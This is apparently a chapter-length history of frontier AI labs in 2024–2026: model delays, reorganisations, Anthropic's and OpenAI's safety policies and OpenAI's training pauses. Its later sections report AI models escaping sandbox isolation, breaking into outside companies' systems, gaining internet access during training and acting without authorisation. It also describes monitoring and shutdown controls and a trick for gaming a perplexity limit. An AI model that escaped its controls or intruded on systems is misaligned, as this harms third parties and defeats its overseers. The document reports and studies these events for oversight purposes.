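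The April rule did not help because it covered model launches but not removals. Tests of GPT-5's answers could not have predicted the protest either, since people were objecting to the loss of GPT-4o, a model they already knew. Altman had the authority to reverse the decision and did so in about a day. But the pressure now came from paying customers who were attached to GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI had concluded three months earlier that users' approval could mislead it.

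## Delayed models and changed priorities, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI first intended to give the name GPT-5 to Orion, a much larger successor to GPT-4, rather than to the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Microsoft had expected Orion around mid-2024, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, but OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and withdrew it from developers less than five months later. OpenAI, Meta and Google all believed in scaling by then, but each still misjudged when a large model would be ready or what to train it for.

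### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

In December 2024 the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had been working on Orion for more than 18 months and had done at least two large training runs, both of which fell short of what the researchers had hoped. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in compute alone. OpenAI was also running short of good new text, so it paid people to write code and solve mathematical problems for the model to learn from.

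A month earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that Orion might not be reliably better at coding than OpenAI's existing models. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but the released model fits their description.

The disappointment was consistent with the scaling law. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, who tried GPT-4.5 before its release, put its pre-training compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Under OpenAI's 2020 formula, 65 times the compute lowers the loss by 19%, and ten times lowers it by 11%. OpenAI was therefore paying far more for a smaller predicted improvement. Karpathy found everything about GPT-4.5 a little better, in ways that were hard to pinpoint.

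Meanwhile, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve some kinds of answers. In September 2024 it released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and found that its scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

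| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| Price per million tokens of output | $10 | $150 | $4.40 |

Scaling had given GPT-4.5 much more factual knowledge, but a small reasoning model was better at mathematics and code, and OpenAI charged about 3% as much per token for it. The saving per answer was smaller than that suggests, because a reasoning model writes many more tokens for each answer. Even so, OpenAI had little reason to use scarce chips for GPT-4.5. At the launch, Altman called it "giant" and "expensive" and said the company had run out of GPUs and could not offer it to all paying subscribers at once. He had already announced that it would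 be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Meta's goal for Llama 4 was to lead the field. On 5 April Meta released two Llama 4 models and described a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. Behemoth used a mixture of experts, with nearly 2 trillion parameters in total and 288 billion in use on any token. Meta was training it on 32,000 GPUs, each doing 390 trillion operations a second, and had prepared more than 30 trillion tokens of data. If Meta used 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives:

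6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and those chips could do it in about seven weeks. Meta had plenty of compute and was willing to use it.

The launch went badly. Meta advertised a high ranking for Maverick, the larger of the two released models, on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. But Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta by then, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral critic, since he had long argued that language models were the wrong route to human-level AI, but LMArena had also complained about the special version at the time.

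Meta did not release Behemoth in 2025, though it had planned to do so in April and then in June. In May the *Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release until autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some staff doubted it was worth releasing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, blamed several technical choices, including a change partway through training in how the model assigned tokens to its experts. Meta had evidently not settled these choices in small experiments before starting the expensive training run.

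Zuckerberg responded by replacing the people in charge. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also offered researchers at rival labs very large pay packages to join. The *New York Times* reported in July that Meta had stopped testing Behemoth and that the new leaders were discussing a closed model instead. Zuckerberg, who had promoted open release since Llama 2, wrote that month that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to share.

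Meta did recover some ground. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, said in August 2026 that Meta had a model ahead of the best one Google had released. By November, a new Google model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Meta was behind Google again. Meta's money and new leadership had made it competitive but had not given it the lead Zuckerberg had wanted from Llama 4.

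### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's second thoughts

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat its rivals' models on most of the standard tests. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, credited better pre-training and post-training. He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". Google's progress suggested that the problems with Orion, which OpenAI had released as GPT-4.5 nine months earlier, were partly specific to OpenAI.

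OpenAI built its reputation on pre-training and was later the first lab with reasoning models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said on a podcast in December that the company had put so much into reasoning over the previous two years that it had lost some of its strength in pre-training. He said he had spent the past six months helping to rebuild that strength.

On 1 December Altman declared a code red, three years after Google had declared one over ChatGPT. According to reports of his memo, OpenAI would postpone advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, an assistant that prepared personalized daily updates. It moved staff to ChatGPT, which Altman wanted to make faster, more reliable and more personal. The *Journal* reported that he also asked for better use of "user signals". Such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic eight months earlier.

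OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a new image generator five days later. The *Journal* reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. OpenAI surely did not build the model in the ten days after the code red, which, like Google's, could speed up only a model that largely existed already.

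Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, so the postponement lasted a couple of months.

### How Google fell behind in coding

In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that even Google had lacked the compute for two frontier projects, so it merged Brain and DeepMind. He said Google then spent "a year, 18 months" rebuilding its systems so that a new model could quickly reach products such as Search, YouTube, Chrome and the Gemini app.

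But some of the most valuable customers wanted coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that write, run and correct software with little supervision. By August 2026 many people regarded Google's products as an afterthought in this market, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times. The agents' skills also proved useful to people who do not program. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for office workers.

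Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had not given coding enough priority. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, before Gemini 3, when Google was focused on defending its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The engineer said that months passed before anyone noticed, and by then the matter had become political.

This is the clearest testimony in Google's history that protecting search affected what a model could do. The engineer claimed that search and chat occupied people who could have been working on something else. Nobody says that Google withheld a good coding model to protect its advertising, as some suspected it had withheld LaMDA. The testimony comes from one anonymous engineer who was unhappy with how things had gone, though Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding.

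A second explanation is a shortage of chips. The Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) drew on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Two of them said that limited computing capacity and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with fewer resources. Google declined to comment on this. The two explanations fit together, because when a lab doesn't have enough chips to work on search, chat and coding at once, the projects its leaders care about least go without. Google had replaced Brain's credit marketplace with a single programme, but people inside that programme were still competing for compute.

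### The missed dates

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Nolan counted three missed deadlines in all. Two of Cai's sources said Google had held the model back because it still trailed its rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding.

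Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a milder explanation in September. He said the team had chosen to pause the model for a while and concentrate on the smaller, cheaper Flash models, according to *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职* (田, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Google had released three Flash models in July. Both accounts can be true, because a disappointing test result is a good reason to work on something else. But Kavukcuoglu's account doesn't explain why Google would announce its flagship for June and then decide that it could wait.

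Google had kept LaMDA internal because it might say something false or offensive, but it delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model was not capable enough. Users might have found the model acceptable a year earlier, but Anthropic and OpenAI had since raised their expectations. Releasing it would have shown publicly that Google was behind, although the delay soon had much the same effect.

When Alphabet reported its results on 22 July, Sundar Pichai admitted that Google had to improve at coding but rejected the idea that it was losing the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). He said the next frontier required a larger base model, Gemini 4, which Google was already training. He also said that new Gemini 4 models would come out almost monthly, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026, *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代*).

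### DeepMind, Google Cloud and Brin

DeepMind also had to compete for chips with Google Cloud, which rents them to other companies. Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $24.8 billion, 82% more than a year earlier, and customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future business. One of Cai's sources described tension between the two divisions over how to share the chips.

In October Pichai said DeepMind's frontier research had first claim on Google's compute, and Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result. He gave no figures for the compute or the lost revenue. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that he also said the chips available in 2026 reflected choices he had made in 2024, because Google plans two to three years ahead.

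That delay may reconcile Pichai's account with the complaints from inside DeepMind. A first claim on supply is worth less when the supply is too small and Google has already promised much of it to customers. Pichai said companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much. If so, part of Google's trouble with coding in 2026 stems from a demand forecast made two years earlier, and no manager could have corrected it quickly.

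Sergey Brin held no executive title, but in April 2026, after Anthropic had previewed its Claude Mythos model, he addressed hundreds of DeepMind employees and urged them to move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin used his influence as a founder to steer resources towards particular areas, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. At an event in June, Brin said of Kavukcuoglu and his team, "I poke and prod him". He admitted this was sometimes disruptive and said it was Kavukcuoglu who organised the groups and got them to deliver.

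### A new head for DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. He became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over operations as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. Jeff Dean and Vinyals left the same day to found a start-up, in which Google would invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June.

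Google announced Hassabis's move and Dean's departure together but said they were unconnected. It did not blame Hassabis for the late model. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Pichai's memo to staff, in which he praised the company's talent and compute but wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work". Google also denied that power was moving from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

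The denial about California is hard to reconcile with the facts. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's headquarters, as had the head of an important coding project, and DeepMind's new head no longer had the title of chief executive. The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions since the 2023 merger. Google therefore had a practical reason to bring Gemini's leaders together.

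Google's refusal to attribute the change to the delay is more believable, at least in part. Hassabis had handed much of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, according to two of Cai's sources. Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, as Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before August 2026. Google was therefore giving formal control to the person who had been in charge while Gemini 3 succeeded and Gemini 3.5 Pro fell behind, so the change seems unlikely to have been a punishment for the missed dates.

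One of Nolan's engineers gave a less flattering explanation, saying that Google usually responds to a serious failure with a huge reorganisation and by reallocating compute. The model's delay may have sped up a transfer of power that was already under way.

### Four Gemini 4 models in five weeks

Google then released four models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. Artificial Analysis put Carbon at the top of its index, nine points above Argon, when Google opened Carbon to selected users (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It ranked Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 at around half the cost per task, so Google had almost closed the gap that had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro.

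The dates make it hard to give the August change much credit.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 July | Pichai said that Gemini 4 was in training and promised almost monthly releases |
| 5 August | Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind's operations |
| 23 September | Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini 4 was in early post-training, the stage after pre-training |
| 13 October | Google released Argon |
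| 28 October | Google opened Carbon to selected users |
| 18 November | Google released Neon |

Only 69 days passed between Kavukcuoglu's appointment and Argon's release. After the 2023 merger, Google took 230 days to launch its first Gemini models. A large pre-training run can take months. By 5 August, Google had already started training Gemini 4, so it must have chosen most of the design and set aside the chips. It had also announced the faster schedule.

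The four models probably share a great deal of earlier work rather than coming from separate projects. They offer different balances of speed and depth, and Google could not have pre-trained Carbon from scratch in the 15 days after Argon came out. The four releases show that Google had become quicker at finishing and launching models, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly it could train them.

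New management could have helped with that last stage. Kavukcuoglu had clear authority to turn the team's attention from Gemini 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4, assign chips to post-training and approve a launch. Leaders at Google Cloud had expected his appointment to ease the quarrel over chips. The *Financial Times* reported in November that his two roles did help to settle it, according to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the reorganisation. The analysis nevertheless concludes that the recent releases cannot be credited directly to the August change.

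Kavukcuoglu himself told the *Financial Times* that AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors had been a major factor in both the quality and the pace of Gemini 4, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He gave no figure for the effect. In 2025, an AI coding agent called AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, which would save less than a day on a three-month run. But between April and September 2026, the share of DeepMind's code changes that involved heavy AI input rose from about 44% to 91%. Most of that period came before the reorganisation or overlapped with Gemini 4's pre-training, so AI assistance had more time to affect the model than the new management did.

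Brin's demands in April, the renewed attention to coding, and the decision to train a larger base model also came early enough to affect the model. Pichai had described the larger base model in July as necessary for reaching the frontier again. Nobody outside Google can separate the effects of these causes, but all of them began before Hassabis stepped aside.

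## Models held back or slowed because of danger, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back models because their abilities were dangerous, while Google was delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was too weak. More training usually improves a weak model, but it can make a dangerous ability worse.

In 2026 OpenAI paused training as well as releases because it had learned that a model could harm outsiders before they could use it. Labs had previously held models back over harms they feared would follow a release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about disinformation, and Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 to avoid starting a race.

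### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Some people who knew Anthropic in its early years believed it would avoid advancing the frontier, the level of the most capable models available. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model, reports that Dario Amodei gave this impression to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in the company. Moskovitz understood that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", and Gwern had a similar impression. The post describes this as Anthropic's attitude around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment".

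In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. If Moskovitz had understood Amodei correctly, the launch came close to breaking a promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier. Whether it broke the promise depended largely on how one read "meaningfully", since GPT-4 was already a year old and Opus led it only narrowly on some tests.

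In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter recalled asking Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions whether the company had broken its word. Many denied that it had. In almost every conversation, they contrasted any vague promise about the frontier with Anthropic's written safety policy, which they called an explicit commitment that the commenter should hold the company to. This account relies on one person's memory of private conversations, but the same discussion quotes a concession that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

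### The rewritten safety policy

Those employees meant the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework Anthropic first published in September 2023. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if scaling outran its safety work, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

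Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It said that if one lab stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the stopped lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

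| | Policy in 2023 and 2024 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | The requirement applies whatever they do | Their conduct determines whether a promise to delay applies |
| Standard for future models | Set safeguards for each level | A strong argument that the risk is contained |

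The new promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
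2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a rival merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

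Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a close race in which even one competitor is careless. Suppose four rivals are near the frontier, and each has an independent 80% chance of convincing Anthropic that its model is safe. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so Anthropic would probably be free to continue. "Racing to the Precipice" also predicted the most danger in a close race when teams know each other's strength. In that model, a team with a long lead can be completely safe and still win, which is much like Anthropic's first situation.

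The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that rivals already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, kept the appendix on competitors.

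The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead release models based on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought that breaking the commitments openly was more honest than breaking them silently later or changing the policy just before a launch. That is a fair defence of how Anthropic made the change, but it does not help people who had trusted the old policy because they expected it to bind the company when stopping became expensive.

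### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had prepared for careless rivals almost a year earlier, when it revised its framework in April 2025. *Preparedness Framework v2* uses two levels of danger. At "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements for one type of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

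OpenAI keeps its requirement unless it can show that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has evidence of a clear lead or of rivals' good behaviour. This difference matters because labs often know little about each other's safeguards. On paper, OpenAI's framework was the stricter of the two after February 2026.

Both companies rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. The idea is sensible if the same few attackers would switch from one model to another. It works less well if each model creates new chances for disaster. Suppose every poorly protected model independently carries a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The fifth lab to release one adds less than seven percentage points to the total risk, which its leaders might consider tolerable, but together the five labs have created a 41% chance of catastrophe.

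### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos but restricted access to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that helps attackers break into systems and helps defenders repair them. Giving defenders access first could allow them time to make repairs. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

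The February policy had not required this restriction. Its table of thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but it had no separate threshold for hacking, so it gave outsiders no fixed standard for judging when a model with Mythos's skills should become public. Anthropic had to use its own judgement, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.

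A model with dangerous skills keeps them when it is released, so a public release depends on safeguards around the model. As safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic lists classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the protections. The same methods suit hacking, but a security engineer and a criminal may make the same request, so a classifier strict enough to stop the criminal will often hinder the engineer.

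Critics said the restriction on Mythos was marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. People had suspected OpenAI of the same tactic with GPT-2. Defenders could reply that Anthropic was turning away paying customers and that the organisations with access could check the model's abilities themselves. The second point is stronger, because chips were so scarce in 2026 that Anthropic might have had to turn some customers away anyway. The restriction could also have been both good publicity and a sensible precaution.

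Anthropic also had a financial reason to end the restriction. It was preparing to go public, and investors would pay more for a company that could sell its best work widely. It filed its prospectus publicly in October, about four months after Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic would have wanted the revenue from wider sales even without a listing, so the dates alone are weak evidence that it released the model because of the listing.

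By August, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users when it introduced the model on 28 October. Labs can also limit access to ration scarce chips, and Google was short of them, so limited access alone doesn't prove that a lab thinks its model is dangerous.

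### The model OpenAI's tests had missed

OpenAI's first suspension of the summer involved a model that only its own staff could use. The company had trained it to work on difficult, open-ended problems for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reported new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

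OpenAI explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something nobody wanted. If each step carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorised action, the chance of at least one such action would be 0.2% for a task of 20 steps and 39% for one of 5,000. A model could therefore pass many short tests and still misbehave regularly on the long tasks it was built for.

A more serious failure occurred the same month, during a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI. A research model got past the controls meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI had no plans to release the model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

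The breach harmed another company even though OpenAI had kept the model internal. This undermined the distinction between internal and released models, which labs had relied on since GPT-2. Keeping a model internal had protected the public from it, though labs learned less about how people would use it.

### The August pause

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

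On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework therefore required safeguards during development. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested smaller ones.

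OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a model takes actions during this stage of training. It may run code and use other tools thousands of times. Training rewards whatever succeeds, so a model that can succeed by breaking a rule may learn to break it.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on internal agents and the largest training runs. Detectors now examined the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's written reasoning and checked its actions for signs of behavior such as data theft. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were to pause the run.

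Monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it covered. It was also limited because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives, according to research at Anthropic and elsewhere cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

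OpenAI stopped some of its work, and Altman told a newsletter that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Axios, Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic had recently disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. The companies' histories would have suggested the opposite positions, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to put safety first.

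The pause was too short to prevent the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff. Altman wanted rival labs to take part. By then, former researchers had published warnings and some employees had resigned.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. Most of that delay came after the human review had begun. If the alert fell under the August rule, staff took far longer than the half hour it allowed.

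OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection, so that a fault in one would not give a model internet access again.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff access to a long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Stronger monitoring and isolation |
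| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Limited internet access during training |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on unauthorised behaviour |

The last decision, to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, came during the September pause. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk that it would act without permission. Persistence had also been the problem with the internal model in July.

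OpenAI announced the delay a day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting about AI, so it had reason to look responsible. But withholding a new product just before a conference for its likely buyers risked losing sales, which suggests that image wasn't the only motive. Employees' objections prevailed this time, though nine months earlier executives had reportedly overruled employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2.

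The pauses bear on Anthropic's argument that a lab which stops alone will fall behind. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in about two months, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was still among the two best models on Artificial Analysis's index. A lab can evidently stop for a few weeks without falling behind, but the pauses don't show whether it could stop for a year, which is closer to what Anthropic was worried about.

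### Reviews before each step

OpenAI explained its new routine on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before outside users get access. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
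| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and their tasks | The model's own training, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI is strictest during research because the models there have not finished their safety training. Research can also involve very large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody can read everything they do. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environment. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program cannot.

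The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September the order took more than two hours to come, so a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which deals with the delay more directly.

Moving a model to internal use is a large step because a model that can edit a company's source code could do damage that no customer ever sees. Before internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. In 2022, by contrast, Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on Bing users before the joint safety board had approved it. The new reviews begin earlier and cover more, but OpenAI's leaders can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

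OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that no lab should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody has studied. Models are also harder to assess than aircraft because a model might try to pass its safety tests.

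### A proposal for shared limits

Every pause put a lab at a competitive disadvantage, as OpenAI kept pointing out. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman asked the other labs to share this burden. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could become. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

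A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity the week before and published OpenAI's results back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is another way to express the loss in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. By the 2020 formula, a model of GPT-2's size has a perplexity of about 10 and one of GPT-3's size about 5, although such figures are comparable only when the models are tested on the same text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid labs from training a model below a certain value until people could understand and monitor its behaviour well enough.

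Publishing the figures showed competitors how far OpenAI had progressed. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A staff member at METR, a research group that tests AI models, thought perplexity was a better guide than compute for this purpose, because much of the recent progress came from using compute more efficiently. A cap on perplexity would account for that progress, unlike a cap on chips.

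Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged a simple limit to be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. Among other faults, they considered it easy to game, because a lab could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test contain a Z and the model gives each of them a one in a billion chance, which is a loss of 20.7. If its loss on everything else is 1.60, the overall result is:

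0.99 × 1.60 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 1.79

By the 2020 scaling law, a loss of 1.79 would suggest a model less than a quarter of the actual size, so the lab would have hidden most of its progress while giving up one letter.

Constantin noted larger gaps in the proposal. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without those details, a lab that suspected its rivals of cheating would have the same reason to keep going as before.

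Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December. He was first author of the 2020 paper whose scaling law for loss helped OpenAI plan GPT-3, and he was now discussing loss as a possible means of slowing AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve. In it, Kaplan wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures and that labs must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

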